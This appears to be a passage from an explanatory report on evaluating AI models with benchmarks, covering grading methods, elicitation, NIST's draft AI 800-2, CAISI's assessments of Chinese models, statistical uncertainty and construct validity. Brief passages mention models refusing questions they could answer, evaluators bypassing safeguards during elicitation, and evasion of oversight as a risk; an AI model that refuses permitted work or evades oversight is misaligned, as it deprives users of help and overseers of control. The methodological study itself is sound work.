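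Exact match compares the answer with a key. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it scores correct answers as wrong if they are in an unexpected form, like the answer above that had no letter. It can also give credit for a lucky guess. Turning an open question into a multiple-choice one makes matching easier but changes what the test measures, since recognising a good laboratory procedure in a list is easier than writing one.

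Unit tests suit computer code because they run the model's program on known inputs and check the outputs, so the wording of the program doesn't matter. But they can miss bugs that appear only on untested inputs. For example, a sorting program that crashes on empty lists can pass if no test includes an empty list. Tests can also be too strict and reject a correct program because it gives a file a different name from the one in the test.

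Human graders can judge whole essays or laboratory plans, but they are slow and expensive. Biderman and colleagues warn that they can also be biased, especially on complex judgements such as whether a claim is true. Two specialists may disagree about whether a plan is usable, so evaluators should have two people mark at least some of the answers.

A language model can do the same job for a fraction of the cost. Evaluators give this model, called the judge, the question, the answer and a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer must contain. The judge may give a high score to a long, confident answer that is wrong, and it may share the mistakes of the model it is marking. The National Fair Housing Alliance used automated scoring to test how language models recommend houses to buyers. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that when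 staff read the raw data, they found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed. They also worried that the provider might withdraw the judge model, which would break the whole pipeline.

The way to check a judge is to have people mark a representative sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's marks. Suppose they mark 200 answers:

| | People: correct | People: wrong |
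|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 90 | 30 |
| Judge: wrong | 10 | 70 |

The judge agrees with the people on 160 answers, or 80 per cent. The judge passes 60 per cent of answers and the people pass 50 per cent, so two markers passing answers at random at those rates would agree half the time by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the judge achieves, which is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

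The direction of the judge's errors matters more here, and kappa doesn't show it. The judge puts the model's score at 60 per cent and the human graders put it at 50, so the judge's score is 10 points too high. If the judge also gives 60 per cent on the other 10,000 answers, the best estimate of the true score is about 50. Prediction-powered inference, which the International Network suggests considering, builds on this correction. Evaluators should make the comparison separately for each model, because a judge that favours a particular style of writing may rank the wrong model first, whereas an equal error for every model wouldn't change the ranking.

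The International Network also points out that automating scoring can lead evaluators to choose questions that a machine can mark. The company would then ask more questions about concentrations and fewer about why an experiment failed, although the latter are closer to the risk.

### Elicitation

If a test is sound, a model that succeeds at the task can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, different tools or a larger budget. Evaluators therefore try to bring out the best performance the model is capable of, which is called elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

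A model can score below its ability for many ordinary reasons. It may refuse a question about toxins that it could answer, or misread the requested format. Evaluators may have set the reasoning effort low to save money. A model can also perform worse through one provider than another, because some providers compress models to run them more cheaply. The International Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences.

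Refusals are especially important for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may find a way around them. For this reason, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. An outside evaluator with ordinary access has to rewrite the prompts or try to bypass the safeguards, and should report the methods used and how well they worked.

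Too much tuning produces the opposite error, an inflated score. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions and reports the best result. If every prompt has a true score of 50 per cent and their scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will still score about 63 per cent on average, with the extra 13 points due to chance.

To prevent this, the International Network recommends dividing the items into three sets. Evaluators use two to five items to experiment, 70 to 80 per cent to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for one final run, which they shouldn't look at until tuning is over. The percentages are only a starting point, since a very large benchmark doesn't need so many items for tuning. A small benchmark leaves few items for the final run, only 10 to 15 if it has 50 agent tasks.

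### Two harnesses, two scores

Changing the harness can change a score even when the model and the tasks stay the same. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a set of puzzles with a standard harness that treats every developer's model alike, but 95 per cent of the same puzzles with a harness that its developer built to manage the text the model has available as it works.

The 60 per cent score can be used to compare the model with others tested under the same conditions. Comparing a rival's standard score with the 95 per cent score, which shows how well the model can do with its own maker's support, would be misleading because the rival might also improve with software built for it. The difference between the model's two scores also does not show progress over time.

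For a dangerous capability, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because a capable attacker will use the best software available. If the puzzles were steps in a cyberattack, an evaluator using only the standard harness would miss more than a third of what the model can do. A buyer choosing between two models could reasonably prefer the standard score, unless they also plan to use the maker's software.

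Independent teams can produce such differences unintentionally. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison in which three implementations of MMLU gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently. When developers copy a rival's published score into their own table, the gap between the two scores may therefore come from a difference in harnesses.

### What NIST AI 800-2 recommends

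NIST's draft AI 800-2, which has nine practices in three parts, covers these choices in order. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026 for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI. NIST's accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

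| Practice | What evaluators do |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Define objectives | State what the results are for and which capability to measure; for high-stakes risks, consider best-case or worst-case behaviour |
| 1.2 Select benchmarks | Document what each benchmark measures, and whether it measures the capability directly or by proxy |
| 2.1 Design the protocol | Choose prompts, tools, budgets and number of trials |
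| 2.2 Write the code | Turn the protocol into software |
| 2.3 Run and track | Carry out the evaluation and keep track of the results |
| 2.4 Debug | Look for faults in the test before trusting the score |
| 3.1 Analyse | Estimate the uncertainty, for example with a confidence interval |
| 3.2 Share | Report results for single items as well as averages; consider releasing transcripts |
| 3.3 Qualify claims | Avoid conclusions that go beyond what the benchmark covers |

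The protocol has to balance conflicting aims. Evaluators want results they can compare across models, conditions that resemble real use, a reasonable cost and, for some purposes, the best performance a model can give. For example, a fixed prompt makes comparison easier but may suit one model badly. To handle these conflicts, the draft recommends deciding on the objective first.

NIST also limits what these tests are for. Smith reports that automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time, and less well where quality is a matter of opinion or people take part in the task. They therefore suit the company's biology questions better than the question of whether patients act on a wrong dose.

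Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. The International Network based its July guide on the draft.

### Objections to the draft

CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, so the public objections are those that organisations released themselves. NIST doesn't seem to have replied to them publicly, though a final version would be the natural place to do so.

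*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, raises the most detailed objection, which is that accuracy alone is not enough to describe an agent. It argues that evaluators should also measure reliability, which it divides into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety (how bad the failures are).

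Two agents with the same score can differ widely in consistency, and a single run won't reveal the difference. Suppose both complete 70 of 100 tasks on average. One always fails the same 30, so its owner can give those to a person. The other has a 70 per cent chance of completing each task in each run, so if the benchmark is run five times, it completes only about 17 tasks in all five runs (0.7^5 = 0.168).

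The researchers support the argument with their own study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which included more than 500 benchmark runs. They ran each task five times and varied the wording of instructions, the format of data and how the tools worked. Agents often coped with a failed connection but went wrong when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. The models are also now about a year old.

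The objection is strong for accidents. A bank whose assistant can move money needs to know how often it sends the wrong amount and how large the error is, and it can't learn either from an average accuracy. The objection matters less for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who can retry with little effort may need only one success. The draft already mentions repeated trials, but mainly as a way to make estimates more precise. It could easily add that the pattern across trials is itself a result, at least for agents.

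A coalition of 18 civil-rights and civil-society organisations, including NFHA, objects to omissions in the first part of the draft. It argues that the choice of what to measure has the highest stakes, and that a well-run evaluation can still miss discrimination if nobody made detecting it an objective. It asks NIST to add tests for disparate treatment, where a model responds differently to identical requests from people of different protected groups, and for disparate impact, where outcomes are worse for one group. It also wants new benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and employment, as well as human review and red teaming alongside automated scores.

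The letter is right that good technique in the later steps can't make up for a bad objective. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation has to measure fairness, among other characteristics, or record that it hasn't, so a lender that tested only accuracy would have a gap. But the draft concentrates on capabilities and is voluntary, so NIST could recommend the tests the coalition wants but not "require" them. The letter gives no figures from NFHA's housing test, which makes it hard to judge how much discrimination a standard benchmark would have missed.

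The Box Commons also complains that the draft treats an evaluation as a single event and gives no advice on when to repeat it. The Princeton researchers credit the draft with tracking results over time, so the gap is probably narrower than The Box Commons suggests. But the draft does not specify which changes, such as a new model version or a changed tool, make an organisation's old score out of date. The Box Commons also wants reports that insurers and other non-technical readers can use, since some of them already rely on evaluation results.

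### The International Network's guide

The International Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, and until recently was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its guide is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. The guide covers setting objectives, selecting benchmarks and running the evaluation in the same order as NIST, but gives more detail on elicitation.

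Its scope is much narrower. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities, in which a model picks from a list or writes an open answer. It leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. It also excludes red teaming, expert assessment, uplift studies, tests of what a model tends to do, and open-world evaluations, a newer kind of test. It excludes tests of agents too, although the Network says that many of its practices apply to them and refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents.

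Of the company's tests for its four risks, the guide fully covers only the public biology benchmark. The questioning by biologists is expert assessment, the attack on a copied hospital network tests an agent, and the rate of wrong doses measures a tendency. The company has no test for evasion of oversight and would have to build one. An evaluator could follow the guide perfectly and still need other methods to assess the most significant risks, which is consistent with the Network's advice to combine automated tests with others.

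### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Edwards. It evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and followed on 1 May 2026 with an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The later evaluation shows how the choice of benchmarks and comparison models affects the headline result.

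The headline was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* explains that CAISI put the model's performance near that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek had described V4 Pro as roughly equal to the newer Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The most detailed account of the method is a secondhand one, takoekino.pro's Russian-language news report *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026). According to the report, CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and the gap between Chinese and American models was widest on the two that were private.

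| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 90% | Opus 4.6: 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software faults | 74% | GPT-5.5: 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | about 32% | GPT-5.5: 71% |

V4 Pro also scored 96 or 97 per cent on three sets of competition mathematics. CAISI used item response theory instead of averaging these percentages. This method, which comes from school testing, estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves. In a simple version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty *b* with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)), which is 50 per cent when θ equals *b*.

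In that version, the information a task provides about a model's ability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance that the model solves it. A task with a 96 per cent chance of success contributes 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.04, while one with a 50 per cent chance contributes 0.25, over six times as much. Easy tasks therefore have little influence on the estimate. This may explain why V4 Pro scored only about 800 on CAISI's overall scale, against 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5, despite coming within a point of Opus 4.6 on science questions.

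In a separate cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse than V4 Pro or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks in that comparison. The filter makes sense for a buyer who wants similar performance at a similar price, but the result covers only one American model, so it doesn't show which country's models are better value in general.

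Critics called the method convenient for an American agency. The Decoder suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points to an independent index from Artificial Analysis on which the gap between the two countries has stayed roughly constant. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the index uses a different mix of tests. CAISI's eight-month figure applies only to its nine benchmarks, and there is almost no gap in mathematics.

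The private benchmarks are a more serious problem because outsiders can't rerun the tests on which V4 Pro did worst, so they can't check whether the harness suited the American models better. But publishing the questions would let developers train on them. NIST has continued to use held-out questions since then. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, on which the best of about 30 models scored roughly 67 per cent. Scale AI, which built it, says the data had to be new to the models for the results to be trustworthy. CAISI could answer much of the criticism while keeping its questions private by publishing its prompts, budgets and harness, along with a few sample tasks.

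CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published another evaluation in July 2026, of the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and tests whether it can develop a complete working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. The American models were unnamed, so a reader can't look up how they did elsewhere. Kimi K3 could still be dangerous despite its lower score, because a model that builds working attacks in even a third of cases could be useful to a criminal who is free to choose his targets.

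## How certain a benchmark score is

In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 science questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 91 per cent. The gap is about two questions. Readers need to know how much each score could vary by chance to judge whether that gap is meaningful.

### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two things a score can describe. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

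Suppose a teacher tests a pupil on the same 20 French words every day for a week. By the end, she will know precisely how well he knows those words, but hardly any more about the rest of his vocabulary than she did after the first day. He may have been lucky or unlucky with the words she picked. An estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain than an estimate of benchmark accuracy because it also depends on this luck.

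Most questions about risk concern generalized accuracy. A company that tests its model on biology questions wants to know whether the model could help with laboratory problems in general, because attackers won't ask the exact questions on the test. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the test covers every case that matters, as when a bank checks its assistant on all 40 interest rates it offers.

### The standard error of a score

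If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is roughly how much the score typically differs from the model's generalized accuracy. For a score of 90 per cent on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/198) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 86 to 94 per cent. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's generalized accuracy.

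The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions (*n*), so halving the margin takes four times as many questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends that developers report the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population, but benchmark writers choose questions they find interesting or that earlier models got wrong. The interval is therefore best read as covering other questions that the same writers might have written in the same way.

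### What repeated runs can fix

A score varies because some questions are harder than others and because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of its score is (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*, where *V* is the variance in its chance of success between questions and *W* is the average variance between its answers to the same question. Repeating the run increases *K*, which reduces only the *W*/*K* term.

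Two models could both score 90 per cent on 198 questions, with Model A always getting the same questions right and Model B having a 90 per cent chance on every question. After one run, each score has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points as an estimate of generalized accuracy. After ten runs, B's standard error falls to 0.7, but A's stays at 2.1 because its answers never change, and only new questions would reduce it.

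Real models fall somewhere in between. Miller considers a model whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across the questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

When a model answers each of 198 questions ten times, the evaluator should average the ten scores for each question and then calculate the standard error from the 198 averages. A common mistake is to count the answers as 1,980 independent results, which for model A would give a standard error of 0.7 points, a third of the correct figure.

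Lowering the temperature so that the model always gives the same answer doesn't make the score more certain. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 40 per cent chance on another, at temperature zero it will always get the first right and the second wrong. This turns variation within questions into variation between them, which repeated runs can't reduce. Miller gives an example in which this triples the smallest variance that repeated runs can achieve.

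### Related questions count for less

The formula also assumes the questions are independent, but benchmarks often include several questions about one passage or the same question translated into many languages. If a model misreads the passage, it will probably get several answers wrong.

Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding the correlations between answers within each group. When Miller applied them to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, RACE-H, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51, so evaluators can't apply the same correction to every benchmark.

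For groups of equal size *m*, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between scores in the same group. Suppose the 198 questions came from 33 passages with six questions each, and *ρ* was 0.5. The factor would be 3.5, so the 198 questions would give only as much precision as about 57 independent ones, and the margin on a score of 90 per cent would be nearly 8 points instead of 4.

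Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how a score's uncertainty changes when many problems share a template. The test used school mathematics problems that computers generate from templates by changing details such as the numbers. A small open model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

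Clustered methods help less when there are few groups, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Qiu got better intervals by estimating *ρ* from earlier results on other questions. The problem was much milder on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two of those projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. When choosing a benchmark, evaluators should therefore check how many separate sources its questions come from. The International Network similarly advises them to look for diverse items, so that a quirk shared by many items is less likely to affect the result.

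### Comparing two models question by question

When two models answer the same questions, a set that happens to be unusually hard lowers both scores, so the difference between the scores is more certain than either score. To benefit from this, evaluators have to compare the models' results question by question instead of comparing their total scores.

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions:

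| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 178 | 2 |
| Model A wrong | 12 | 8 |

Model A scores 90 per cent and model B scores 95. If we know only the totals, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is 2.6 points. The confidence interval for B's lead runs from just below zero to about 10 points, so B might not be better. A paired comparison gives each question a difference of −1, 0 or 1 and calculates the standard error of those differences, which is 1.8 points. The interval is then about 1 to 9 points, and B's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The extra information comes from the 14 questions that only one model answered correctly. B was correct on 12 of them.

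A reader can make this comparison only if the evaluators publish results for each item, as NIST's draft AI 800-2 recommends. Even then, it would not show that the one-point gap on GPQA-Diamond reflects a real difference. If the models disagreed on just two questions and Opus 4.6 got both right, that could happen by chance as easily as two heads in two coin tosses.

Evaluators can also calculate in advance how small a difference between models a benchmark could detect. Under Miller's assumptions, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of three points requires about 970 independent questions. With 198 questions, the smallest difference detectable with the same probability is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. These figures assume that the questions vary widely in difficulty. The smallest detectable difference would be lower for two models that both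 score around 90 per cent, but still well above one point.

### The mixed model in AI 800-3

Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It describes each answer as the result of the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. A simple version is

log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *θ*ᵢ + *u*ⱼ, where *u*ⱼ ~ N(0, *σ*²).

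Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that AI model *i* answers question *j* correctly, *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, and *u*ⱼ is how easy the question is compared with the average. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It can take any value, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1.

This is the same curve as in the item response theory that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last part adds the assumption that the questions are random draws from a population whose difficulties follow a bell curve. A model with *θ* = 2.2 has a 90 per cent chance of answering an average question correctly and a 55 per cent chance on a harder one with *u* = −2. Its generalized accuracy is its average chance over the whole population of questions, about 80 per cent if *σ* is 2.

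Defence testers use mixed-effects models to account for differences between test days, so that a few days of trials can support conclusions about other days (Mobility Engineering Tech, *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*). *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents a version with further levels for subjects and benchmarks. This version can use an AI model's results on one reasoning test to improve the estimate for another, which helps when there are fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

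Keller and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models' answers to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test. They compared it with two simpler methods. One treats the score as a plain average and uses the ordinary standard error, and the other uses repeated trials on each question without a mixed model. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond.

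| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Repeated trials on each question | Valid and narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, with extra assumptions |

The three methods gave similar estimates of accuracy, so the mixed model's advantage was precision. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that one AI model beats another can therefore be true for the 198 questions but unproven for science questions in general.

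The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how the models did. A set of models averaged about 83 per cent on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, reading tables and judging logical arguments. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their success varied more from question to question. An evaluator with money for more testing should probably add questions to the table task and repeat the logic questions more times.

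The extra precision depends on assumptions. The simple version above assumes that the questions are a fair sample of the population and that their difficulties follow a bell curve. A benchmark of very easy and nearly impossible questions would violate the second assumption. The formula also assumes that a question is equally hard for every model after accounting for general ability, which would be wrong if one developer had trained its model heavily on chemistry. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. For a benchmark with a thousand varied questions, the plain average with a correct standard error is probably good enough, and it is much easier to explain.

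### Ten attempts at a network attack

Agent tasks are so expensive to run that evaluators often have few results. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described ten attempts by an Anthropic model at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The Institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of the 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average. In May, the Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

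The ordinary standard error is unreliable with so few results. If a model failed all ten attempts, *p* would be 0 and so would the standard error, as though the evaluators were certain it could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time. For a single model's score they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

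(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent.

On 198 questions at 90 per cent, the Wilson interval is 85.0 to 93.4 per cent, almost the same as the ordinary one. For a model that fails ten attempts out of ten, it runs from 0 to about 28 per cent. For the two checkpoints, it gives:

| Checkpoint | Completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
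| April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| May | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

The intervals overlap a great deal, but overlap is only a rough guide, and a direct test of the difference is better. If the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the split would be at least as uneven as six to three about 37 per cent of the time. The counts alone therefore don't establish whether the newer checkpoint is better at this attack. A jump from 15 to 75 per cent would also be consistent with both intervals. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 30 to 60 per cent, the Institute would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint, at up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

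The Institute had other evidence of improvement, because the newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had never completed it. Counting the steps completed in each attempt would give more information from the same runs, but the 320 steps in ten attempts are not independent results, because an agent that gets stuck at step 12 never reaches step 13.

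These intervals describe the chance of completing one particular network. In AI 800-3's terms, ten attempts are ten runs of a single item, so even a thousand attempts would give little evidence about other networks. The Institute also points out that this network had no active defenders, and a confidence interval does not account for their absence.

Small samples cause particular trouble when a safety rule depends on a fixed score. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25 per cent threshold, and note that it would be odd to call 24.9 per cent harmless and 25.1 per cent risky. The April result of 30 per cent is above such a threshold, but its interval extends well below 25 per cent. A developer could decide in advance to treat the threshold as crossed whenever the upper end of the interval is above it. This cautious rule would also give the developer a reason to run more attempts.

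### Success on average, at least once or every time

Evaluators can summarise repeated attempts by the average success rate *p*, by pass@*k* (the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds), or by the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which is *p*^*k* if the attempts are independent. The table shows these measures for the April checkpoint with *k* = 5.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% range | Type of risk it suits |
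|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 30% | 11% to 60% | Harm that depends on how often single attempts succeed or fail |
| At least one success in five | 83% | 43% to 99% | Misuse by someone who can retry cheaply |
| Five successes in five | 0.2% | 0% to 8% | Accidents in a system that has to work every time |

For a network attack, the second measure is usually the relevant one, but only if failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker. The Institute's simulation had no penalty for setting off security alerts. If a real company would notice the first failed attempt and lock the attacker out, the average success rate would be a better guide.

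The third measure matters to a hospital that relies on an agent to update prescriptions. An agent that updates each prescription correctly 99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 in a row right.

For the second and third measures, evaluators need to run each task several times and calculate the measure for each task before averaging. A benchmark's average score isn't enough, because models with the same average can differ widely in consistency.

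The measures can also need different error bars. Qiu's correction for related problems worked well for average success but was not enough for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. With 100 problems from ten templates, the corrected 95 per cent intervals for that chance contained the true value only 76 per cent of the time.

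## When a benchmark score does not show what it seems to show

A confidence interval around a benchmark score accounts for chance in which questions the writers picked and how the model answered them, but not for a wrong answer key, questions the model saw in training, or a test that measures something other than what its writers intended. Adding more questions of the same kind would narrow the interval without fixing these problems.

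### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the company with the four risks uses multiple-choice questions to test whether its model can find faults in laboratory procedures, and the right option is usually the longest. A model that has learned to choose the longest option would score well without knowing any biology. Another model might know the biology but lose marks because it misreads the answer format. The company would learn little about the risk from either score.

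In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected to treating a few popular benchmarks, such as GLUE for language, as measures of general ability. They argued that a benchmark cannot represent everything a model might have to do, because it is a finite collection put together by particular people. The objection is a little weaker now that one model can handle exams, code and pictures, since many models at the time needed separate training for each task. But it still applies whenever someone uses a score on a set of questions to make a claim about something as broad as "reasoning".

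In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how carefully benchmark writers draw conclusions from scores. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what its writers wanted to measure, what task they set, how they scored it and what they concluded.

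Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one of these areas. The table lists the review's eight recommendations with the most relevant counts.

| Recommendation | What the experts found |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Measure that and nothing else | 21.1% required a structured answer format, which can itself trip up a model |
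| Choose representative tasks | 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to obtain |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% took some items from existing benchmarks |
| Prepare for contamination | No count; the advice includes keeping some items secret |
| Compare models statistically | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyse the errors | No count; the advice is to check whether failures have an unrelated cause |
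| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% presented some evidence |

AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model that does well on AIME may still make mistakes with larger numbers, and its score would not show this.

These percentages are approximate because many of the judgements were hard. When two experts read the same 46 articles, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which probably include many tests of dangerous capabilities. The review is strong evidence about academic practice up to 2024, but weaker evidence about the tests that now inform release decisions.

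Benchmark writers can follow all eight recommendations and still produce an invalid test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of validity in the scores. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models similarly, and their rankings should agree less with those from a reasoning benchmark. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared the rankings on the remaining 48.

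Models ranked in much the same order on capability benchmarks, whatever the benchmarks were meant to measure. Rankings on a reasoning test and a knowledge test agreed about as closely as rankings on two reasoning tests. This partly answers the objection from 2021, since a model's score on one capability test gives some indication of its scores on the others. But a developer who reports separate scores for "reasoning" and "knowledge" may be reporting nearly the same thing twice.

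Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, in that those with the same label often disagreed. The clearest case is accuracy on BBQ, a social-bias test. One item describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new models, so a buyer who reads it as a measure of fairness may be looking at another measure of reasoning.

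In a joint analysis, benchmarks with the same format tended to agree more than benchmarks with the same subject, and those that use a language model as judge formed a separate group. An evaluator who wants to confirm a result should therefore use a second test with a different format. If both tests use the same kind of judge, their agreement may come from the judge.

Weak agreement between benchmarks does not prove that a safety benchmark is bad, because "safety" can cover several unrelated qualities. The tests distinguished qualities well when those qualities were narrowly defined. For example, refusal benchmarks measure whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks measure whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones. As expected, models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal. But this check needs dozens of models and several benchmarks for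 the same quality. A company that has just written its first test for evasion of human oversight has neither, so it can only define the behaviour precisely and read the transcripts.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Even a well-chosen task gives a misleading score if the scoring rule rejects correct answers or the model has already seen them. Both happened with SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark. In each of its 500 tasks, the model receives a bug report for an open-source program and the code from before the repair, and succeeds if its new code passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three engineers had examined each of 1,699 earlier tasks and the faulty ones had been removed.

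OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 of the benchmark's tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned. In one task, a correct fix failed unless it contained a function named "get_annotation". In others, the tests also checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out.

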